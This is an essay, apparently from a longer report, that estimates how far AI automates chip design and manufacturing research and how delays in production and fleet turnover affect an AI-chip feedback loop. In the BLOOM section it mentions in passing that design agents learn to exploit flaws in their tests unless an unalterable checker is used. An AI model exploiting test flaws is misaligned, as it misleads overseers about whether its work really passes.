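Critics doubt that AlphaChip beats older software. The *Nature* paper reported results for only five blocks of a TPU, according to the encyclopaedia article *AlphaChip (controversy)*. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer, argued in an internal analysis drafted in 2022 that established methods did better in a fair comparison. Google declined to publish it. According to another version of *AlphaChip (controversy)*, *Nature* later added a note that the study had used starting positions from commercial design software without disclosing this. *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* (Oladimeji, 2024) quotes the chip-design researcher Igor Markov as saying that the method is worse than human designers, commercial software and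 simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the good ones.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reply in *That Chip Has Sailed* that a replication critical of their method, AlphaChip, didn't run it properly. The replication skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. These are serious flaws, but they don't show how AlphaChip compares with commercial tools. Communications of the ACM reported in 2024 that experts had been asking for more than three years for proof that AlphaChip at least equals those tools.

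Estimates of f depend on the choice of baseline. Chip designers have used layout software for decades, so its contribution is already part of the historical r of about 5. If AlphaChip is only as good as that software, it has added almost nothing to research effort.

### From single circuits to whole processors

AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, works on code instead of layouts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic scoring test. A language model then proposes changes to the program, and the system keeps the versions that work and score best. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found an unusual but efficient circuit that Google built into its next generation of TPUs, and that Google's designers now use AlphaEvolve regularly. Google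 DeepMind gives no figure for how much the circuit improved the whole chip.

Nvidia's internal tools have also worked on small parts of chip design. PrefixRL, which Nvidia trained by reinforcement learning, designed an adder 25 percent smaller than a commercial tool's at the same speed. The H100's generation contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. If each has a few thousand transistors, they make up less than 0.1 percent of the H100's 80 billion. In 2023 Nvidia also trained a language model, ChipNeMo, on its own design documents. It answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for design software and summarised bug reports, which saves time but leaves the design decisions to people.

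AI agents in 2026 take on much larger tasks. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. Twelve hours later it had produced a complete layout that ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, with performance similar to a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The layout used an academic model of a 7nm process, so no factory has made the chip.

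Two months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* that an improved agent had designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours, starting from little more than a research paper on memory compression. The agent laid out the design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but tested it only in simulation. On TSMC's 16nm process, the design would cover about 5.7 square millimetres, less than 1 percent of the area of a large AI chip. Verifying the design and getting signals to arrive on time used the most computing, as they do in human projects. Human review had become the main bottleneck.

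*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured gain. AI agents worked without human help to improve BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers at Berkeley had developed for more than a decade. Some agents each studied one of 11 parts of the processor and proposed a change. Others wrote the code, fixed bugs and shortened the slowest signal paths. A separate system that the agents couldn't alter tested every version, because agents otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the test.

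In under a month the agents made the processor 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The new design completed 85 percent more instructions per clock cycle and ran at a 27 percent higher clock speed, but took up 33 percent more area, so performance per unit of area rose about 1.8-fold. Cui and colleagues measured instructions per cycle by simulating the processor on FPGAs, and estimated the clock speed with design software for an old 130nm process. They had spent many months developing the system before the final run.

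This is strong evidence that AI can do architecture and logic design, but weaker evidence that it can do so at the frontier. BOOM lacked many features that commercial processors have had for years, and catching up is easier than finding something new. Secrecy is another obstacle. Cui and colleagues used the 130nm process because manufacturers don't allow outside AI models access to the data for advanced processes.

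### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) said in June that its models had sped up parts of the work on Jalapeño, its chip for running AI models. It and Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a design goes to the factory, in nine months. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that AI had also helped engineers compare possible designs, shorten verification and improve the arithmetic circuits.

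*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that AI reduced the area of the matrix-multiplication engines by 10 percent and of another group of arithmetic units by 8 percent. If these parts cover half the chip, the total saving is 4 or 5 percent of the chip's area. At its recent growth rate, price-performance improves by that much in about six weeks.

The speed of the project is more impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from AI. Leading-edge designs usually take 18 to 36 months. A nine-month design would imply that AI did two thirds of the work, assuming that the design would otherwise have taken 27 months and that AI did its tasks instantly while people did the rest at their normal speed. But Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which implies only 11 percent if the design would otherwise have taken 18 months. OpenAI's experienced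 team, large budget and help from Broadcom may also explain some of the speed. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear whether the two companies used AI extensively.

### Products and start-ups

Commercial design agents are only now becoming widely available. The design-software company Synopsys has announced a set of seven agents called Autopilot and plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). ChipAgents, a start-up that sells agents for design and verification, raised 60 million dollars in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*).

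Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini of the AlphaChip team, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). The company's DAC profile, *Ricursive*, describes its aim as a closed loop between AI and the hardware it runs on. The funding and valuation reflect what investors expect AI to do, so they are poor evidence of what it does now.

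Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting chip design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. It also reports that newcomers are held back mainly because most real chip designs, and the experience behind them, stay inside the companies that made them. An AI agent can learn to write ordinary software from public code, but it has far fewer modern AI chip designs to learn from.

### How long the physical steps take

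Experiments have become slower as chips have advanced, because newer chips need more mask layers. A mask layer is the set of steps that adds one pattern to the wafer, and each takes a factory about 1 to 1.5 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The trade association ECIA gives 40 to 50 mask layers for a 28nm chip and about 100 for a 5nm chip, so a wafer takes roughly 40 to 75 days at 28nm and 100 to 150 days at 5nm.

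The typical cycle time for 2nm chips is 120 days, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, aims for 50 days, and 15 for urgent orders, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. It doesn't plan mass production until 2027.

Packaging and testing add more time. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), citing Reuters, puts the wait from tape-out to a finished chip at about six months and the cost at tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025 and had been testing actual chips for three months by August 2026, which fits the six-month estimate. A set of masks for TSMC's 2nm process alone costs more than 30 million dollars, by Krishna and colleagues' estimate, so a company that used AI to produce ten alternative designs would pay over 300 million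 dollars to try them all at full scale.

Developing a new process takes even longer. TSMC's 3nm process began shipping about two and a half years after 5nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, and 2nm followed about three years later. At 120 days per wafer, three years allow only nine complete experiments in a row. Engineers speed this up by running many wafers in parallel and testing short sequences of steps separately, but they still need complete wafers to learn how all the steps work together.

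### If design became ten times faster

Suppose a new AI chip takes 24 months to design. The factory then needs six months to produce the first chips, engineers test them for three, and a corrected version takes another six. The table shows what happens if AI cuts design time by 90 percent.

| Months | Today | Design 90% faster | Also no errors to correct | Also first chips in two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
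| Design | 24 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| First chips | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrected chips | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

Making design ten times faster makes the whole project only 2.2 times faster. Even with instant design, the project would take 15 months. Once design is fast, getting the chip right the first time saves more time than speeding up design any further, so verification becomes the most valuable task to automate.

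AI could have shortened Jalapeño's actual schedule even less. Shan and colleagues expect most of its production at the end of 2027, about 41 months after work began. If AI had done the first 16 months of work in 1.6 months, the total would have fallen by only about a third.

The gain is smaller for a new manufacturing process. If a process takes 36 months to develop and thinking accounts for 30 percent of that time, doing the thinking ten times as fast reduces the total to about 26 months.

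These delays don't limit how many projects run at once. Nvidia can release a new generation every year because its teams work on several at the same time, and AI could multiply the number of designs under way. But engineers would still have to start each generation before they had learned much from the previous one.

### Is thinking 60 percent of the input?

Davidson and colleagues assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research. This looks about right for design. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of a 3nm design at 600 to 650 million dollars and says that roughly 50 to 70 percent of design cost is human labour. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has a reason to emphasise labour that AI could replace, but no better figure seems to be public.

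On these numbers, AI that did 90 percent of the human work at negligible cost would cut the cost of a $625 million design to about $290 million. Most of the remaining cost would be for masks, computing, software licences and test equipment.

Manufacturing research needs more equipment, so labour's share is probably lower there than in design research. If that share is 30 to 50 percent, and design and manufacturing research each make up half of the total, labour accounts for 40 to 60 percent of all chip research. The midpoint, 50 percent, would lower r from 5 to 2.5, rather than to the 3 that Davidson and colleagues use.

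Huxiu puts labour in chip design at more than 80 billion dollars a year, about three quarters of the roughly 108 billion that the whole industry spent on research in 2025. This higher share is misleading because the 80 billion may include design teams at companies like Apple and Google, whose budgets aren't in the industry total.

Labour is also an imperfect measure of thinking. Some of it is physical work, such as handling wafers and repairing machines, which AI can't do without robots. But part of the money spent on software licences and ready-made circuit designs pays for other companies' thinking, and AI could replace some of that too. The first error overstates how much of the work AI could do and the second understates it, and nobody has measured either.

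### Could simulation replace experiments?

Simulation has already replaced most experiments in chip design. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5 percent of the real chip. The remaining limit is often computing power. For example, Verkor's agent could test its accelerator on only 64 tokens of text at a time because it had too few servers. Better chips would relax that limit.

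In manufacturing, simulation has to be far more accurate to be equally useful. In the earlier example of 100 patterning passes, a loss of 0.2 percent per pass gave a yield of 82 percent. A loss of 0.4 percent would give only 67 percent, so a simulation that was off by 0.2 percentage points per pass could be off by 15 points on the final yield. Many defects also come from dust, impure chemicals or machines that have drifted out of adjustment, and engineers can't simulate these problems if they don't know about them.

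Simulation can still show which experiments aren't worth running. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a chip-printing start-up, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster, which lets it simulate larger areas of a chip. The speedup isn't yet evidence that the company needs fewer wafers.

Faster factories might help more than better simulation. Nine experiments run one after another, at 120 days each, take about three years. If simulation made half of them unnecessary, the rest would take about a year and a half. If all nine ran at Rapidus's target of 15 days for urgent orders, they would take four and a half months. But a factory can only rush a few wafers at a time, because each rushed wafer delays the rest.

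### An estimate of the automated share

A rough estimate of f treats design and manufacturing research as equally valuable and averages AI's share of each. In design, agents can now write and test small processors, but people still set the goals, review the results and do most of the work on the largest chips. A share of 15 to 25 percent seems reasonable. In manufacturing research, there is little public evidence of AI doing more than speeding up simulation, so 2 to 5 percent is a generous guess. The average gives an f of about 9 to 15 percent.

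Companies may be further ahead than they have disclosed. If AI does 40 percent of design work and 5 percent of manufacturing research, f is about 22 percent, just above the 20 percent needed for acceleration when r is 5. This scenario would require chip designers to trust agents with their most closely guarded projects, and it's unclear from the best public example, Jalapeño, whether they do.

The share could rise quickly in design, where a better model can take over several tasks at once and the results are easy to test in simulation. But if AI did every design task that consists only of thinking, and its share of manufacturing research stayed the same, f would reach only about 30 to 40 percent. Going further depends on AI directing experiments in factories, where manufacturers keep their data secret and each result can take months.

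## Why do better chips reach AI only through new production?

A better chip design adds to AI's computing power only as factories make chips to the new design and companies install them, because it doesn't improve existing chips. This delay can put off the fastest growth by two or three years, but it doesn't change how high returns to research must be for the chip-technology loop to accelerate. Chip sales grew so quickly in 2025 that most AI computing power was less than a year old. New designs therefore spread fast now, but new manufacturing processes and tools take much longer.

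### Copying software and making chips

Suppose a company runs a million AI chips. If an engineer halves the computation its models need, the company can install the new program on every chip within days and get twice as much work from them. If a chip designer instead finds a way to make chips twice as fast, the million chips the company already has get no faster. The company has to wait for new ones, pay for them and find the electricity to run them.

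Some software improvements also take time, because the company has to train a new model. Forethought puts this delay at about three months, and later adjustments to a trained model take much less. Forethought estimates that chip factories need months to adopt a change in technology and many months to produce a stock of new chips.

An AI company can also get more computing power by taking over chips that someone else was using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Taking over chips doesn't add to the world's total, and it can't continue for long. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of working AI chips, weighted by computing power, at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their computing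 power every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production allowed. The *Takeoff speeds report* predicts that chip supply will be the main limit on how many AI systems can run.

### The stock equation

The yearly change in total computing power equals the number of chips produced times their quality, minus retirements:

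$$K_{t+1} - K_t = N_t A_t - \delta K_t$$

Here K is the computing power of the installed base, N is the number of chips factories make in a year, and A is the performance of each new chip. δ (delta) is the fraction of the installed base companies retire each year.

Imagine a fleet of 100 chips that each provide one unit of computing power. Each year, companies add 50 chips and retire 20 percent of the fleet. The table shows what happens if all new chips suddenly become twice as good.

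| Years after the improvement | Total with the old design | Total with the new design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 130 | 180 | 38% |
| 2 | 154 | 244 | 58% |
| 3 | 173 | 295 | 70% |
| 5 | 201 | 369 | 84% |
| 10 | 234 | 457 | 95% |

In each row, the gain equals the share of the fleet that factories have made since the improvement. After one year, for example, 50 of the 130 chips are new, so the gain is 38 percent. It approaches 100 percent only as the last old chips leave the fleet. Sales data can therefore show how quickly a better design would spread through the real installed base.

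As long as new chips keep improving, the average chip in service remains worse than the newest one. Suppose chip output is constant, new chips improve at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year, and companies retire old ones at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. The average chip in service is then a third as good as the newest one, or about as good as a new chip was nearly three years earlier.

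### The threshold stays the same

The threshold of r × f > 1 came from a model in which AI researchers got the benefit of better chips immediately. With the stock equation, the amount of AI research depends on K, the whole installed base, instead of on A, the newest design. If chip output is constant and chip performance grows at a steady continuous rate g, the stock settles at

$$K = \frac{N A}{g + \delta}$$

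Total computing power is then proportional to the performance of the newest chips. When new chips become twice as good, total computing power also doubles, but after a delay. AI research effort rises by the same factor as it would without the delay, so the threshold doesn't change.

Once the loop starts to accelerate, g rises and the stock falls further behind the newest chips. This lag slows the acceleration but can't end it. If g stopped rising, the stock would return to a fixed proportion of A. Research effort would then grow faster than the cumulative total again, which would push g up. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise prove in their growth model that depreciation doesn't change whether growth is explosive.

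The next table shows how much later the acceleration comes. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of the loop's speed, including an r of 5. In the delayed rows, the fleet starts at 100 chips and output stays at 50 a year.

| AI's share of chip research | When AI gets the benefit | First doubling of chip performance | 1,000-fold improvement | Performance becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
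| 60% | Immediately | 2.2 years | 8.7 years | 9.3 years |
| 60% | Through new production | 2.2 years | 10.4 years | 12.3 years |
| 100% | Immediately | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 100% | Through new production | 2.0 years | 6.5 years | 6.8 years |

The first doubling takes the same time either way, because the fleet's computing power initially grows about as fast as chip performance. The two cases diverge later. With full automation, the fleet's computing power has risen only about 100-fold by the time the newest chips are 1,000 times as good. Even the delayed rows are optimistic, because they include no lag between researchers finishing a design and factories starting to make it.

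### How quickly does the real fleet turn over?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Fewer were in use, because data centres need time to install them. Chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery. By late that year, it took only weeks.

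The total roughly tripled in 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Most of the installed base is therefore very new. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates shows that chips sold in the year to September 2025 provided about 70 percent of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and chips sold in the two years to September 2025 provided 94 percent. If every chip sold in that last year had been twice as powerful, the total in September 2025 would have been about 70 percent higher, compared with 38 percent in the invented fleet. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's share will settle at about 60 percent, before counting retirements.

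Nvidia's Blackwell chips show that production can switch to a new generation well before the installed base does. In the last quarter of 2024, Blackwell made up 41 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold. Three quarters later it made up 95 percent, but only 54 percent of all the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022. The previous generation, Hopper, had just fallen below half of that total, three years after its first sales. Epoch AI found that when Nvidia's total was growing more slowly, at 2.3-fold a year, a generation typically took about four years to fall below half.

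Individual companies' fleets can become mostly new at a similar speed. OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so about three quarters of its capacity was new. OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts and keeps them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it added the new chips to its older ones.

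This fast turnover depends on the boom in production. If output stayed constant, performance grew 40 percent a year and 20 percent of chips were retired each year, chips made in the latest year would provide only 45 percent of the total. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching 1 trillion dollars a year, so it can't keep growing at its recent pace for long unless the economy grows much faster too. If the boom ends before AI does most chip research, better designs will take longer to spread than they do today.

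### How long do AI chips last?

Epoch AI estimates that a typical Nvidia AI chip probably stays in service for three to six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the exact figures controversial and doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals.

The dispute is mainly about company accounts. A company that spreads the cost of its chips over six years reports half the annual expense of one that spreads it over three, so its profits look higher at first. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon, citing the fast pace of AI development, shortened its assumption for some servers from six years to five. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of understating depreciation, because Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years.

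A chip's accounting life is a poor guide to how long it keeps working. A company can keep using a chip after writing off its full cost, and a chip can lose most of its resale value while it still runs well.

The dispute currently makes little difference to total AI computing power. In the same sales data, chips more than two years old provided only about 6 percent of the total in September 2025, and those more than three years old about 1 percent. The data leave out some older chips, so the true shares were slightly higher, but even if every chip had failed after two years, the total would have been only a little lower.

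Chip lifetimes would matter more if output stopped growing. If output were constant and new chips improved at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year, a fleet whose chips all last six years would have about 30 percent more computing power than one whose chips all last three.

Companies may retire working chips to free up electricity for better ones. At rated power, Nvidia's B300 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the A100 of 2020, but only 1.3 times as much as the H100. A data centre that has run out of power would therefore gain much more by replacing A100s than H100s. But high demand keeps old chips in use. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year, which made it more profitable to keep older ones running.

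Retiring chips sooner doesn't make the feedback loop stronger. If companies in the invented example retired 40 percent of the fleet each year instead of 20, the gain from the new design after one year would be 45 percent instead of 38. But total computing power would be 160 instead of 180, because the extra retirements remove chips that could have done research.

### Which improvements arrive first?

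The delay before production starts depends on what researchers have improved. The ranges below are rough guesses based on a few recent examples, and they don't include the time needed to replace the installed base.

| Improvement | What has to happen first | Delay from finished research to large-scale sales |
|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing process | Make masks, then produce, package and test the chips | 6 to 18 months |
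| New process in an existing factory | Install equipment, raise yields and design chips for the process | 1 to 4 years |
| New tool that needs a new factory | Build the tools and the factory, then develop a process around them | 4 to 10 years |

A new design can reach customers quickly because the factory can already make that kind of chip. Forethought cites some of Nvidia's design work as research that doesn't require refitting factories. Blackwell nearly fits this description, since it uses an improved version of the TSMC process used for the H100. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and by early 2025 it made up most of the computing power the company sold.

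New processes can take years to reach AI chips even after they work. TSMC began volume production at 3nm at the end of 2022, but AMD's first AI chips on that process went on sale only in mid-2025. Nvidia's first, Rubin, had only recently begun shipping by October 2026, and Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July, according to Epoch AI. Some of this wait was a choice, because the low yields of a new process hurt large AI chips much more than small phone chips. The second and third rows are also hard to separate, because a new process often gets a new building, as when TSMC built new factories for 2nm.

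New chipmaking tools take the longest to reach production. ASML delivered the first parts of a High-NA EUV machine to Intel at the end of 2023, and TSMC doesn't plan to adopt the technology until 2030. Factories are also slow to build, even when the process is familiar. TSMC started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024, with a process it already used in Taiwan.

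Forethought's estimate of months therefore fits chip designers much better than toolmakers. In a discussion of the estimate, Davidson agreed that improvements at ASML would take longer because they often require new factories.

Companies that wanted fast AI progress would probably start with the improvements that have the shortest delays. Forethought expects them to improve software first, then chip designs that need no refitting, and also to look for ways to build factories faster. But the historical r of about 5 includes gains from designs, processes and tools together, so design work alone has lower returns. If it supplied half of those gains, its r would be 2.5. AI would then have to do more than 40 percent of design research for design progress to accelerate by itself, compared with perhaps 15 to 25 percent now. Designers could also run out of improvements on existing processes before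 better processes and tools were ready.
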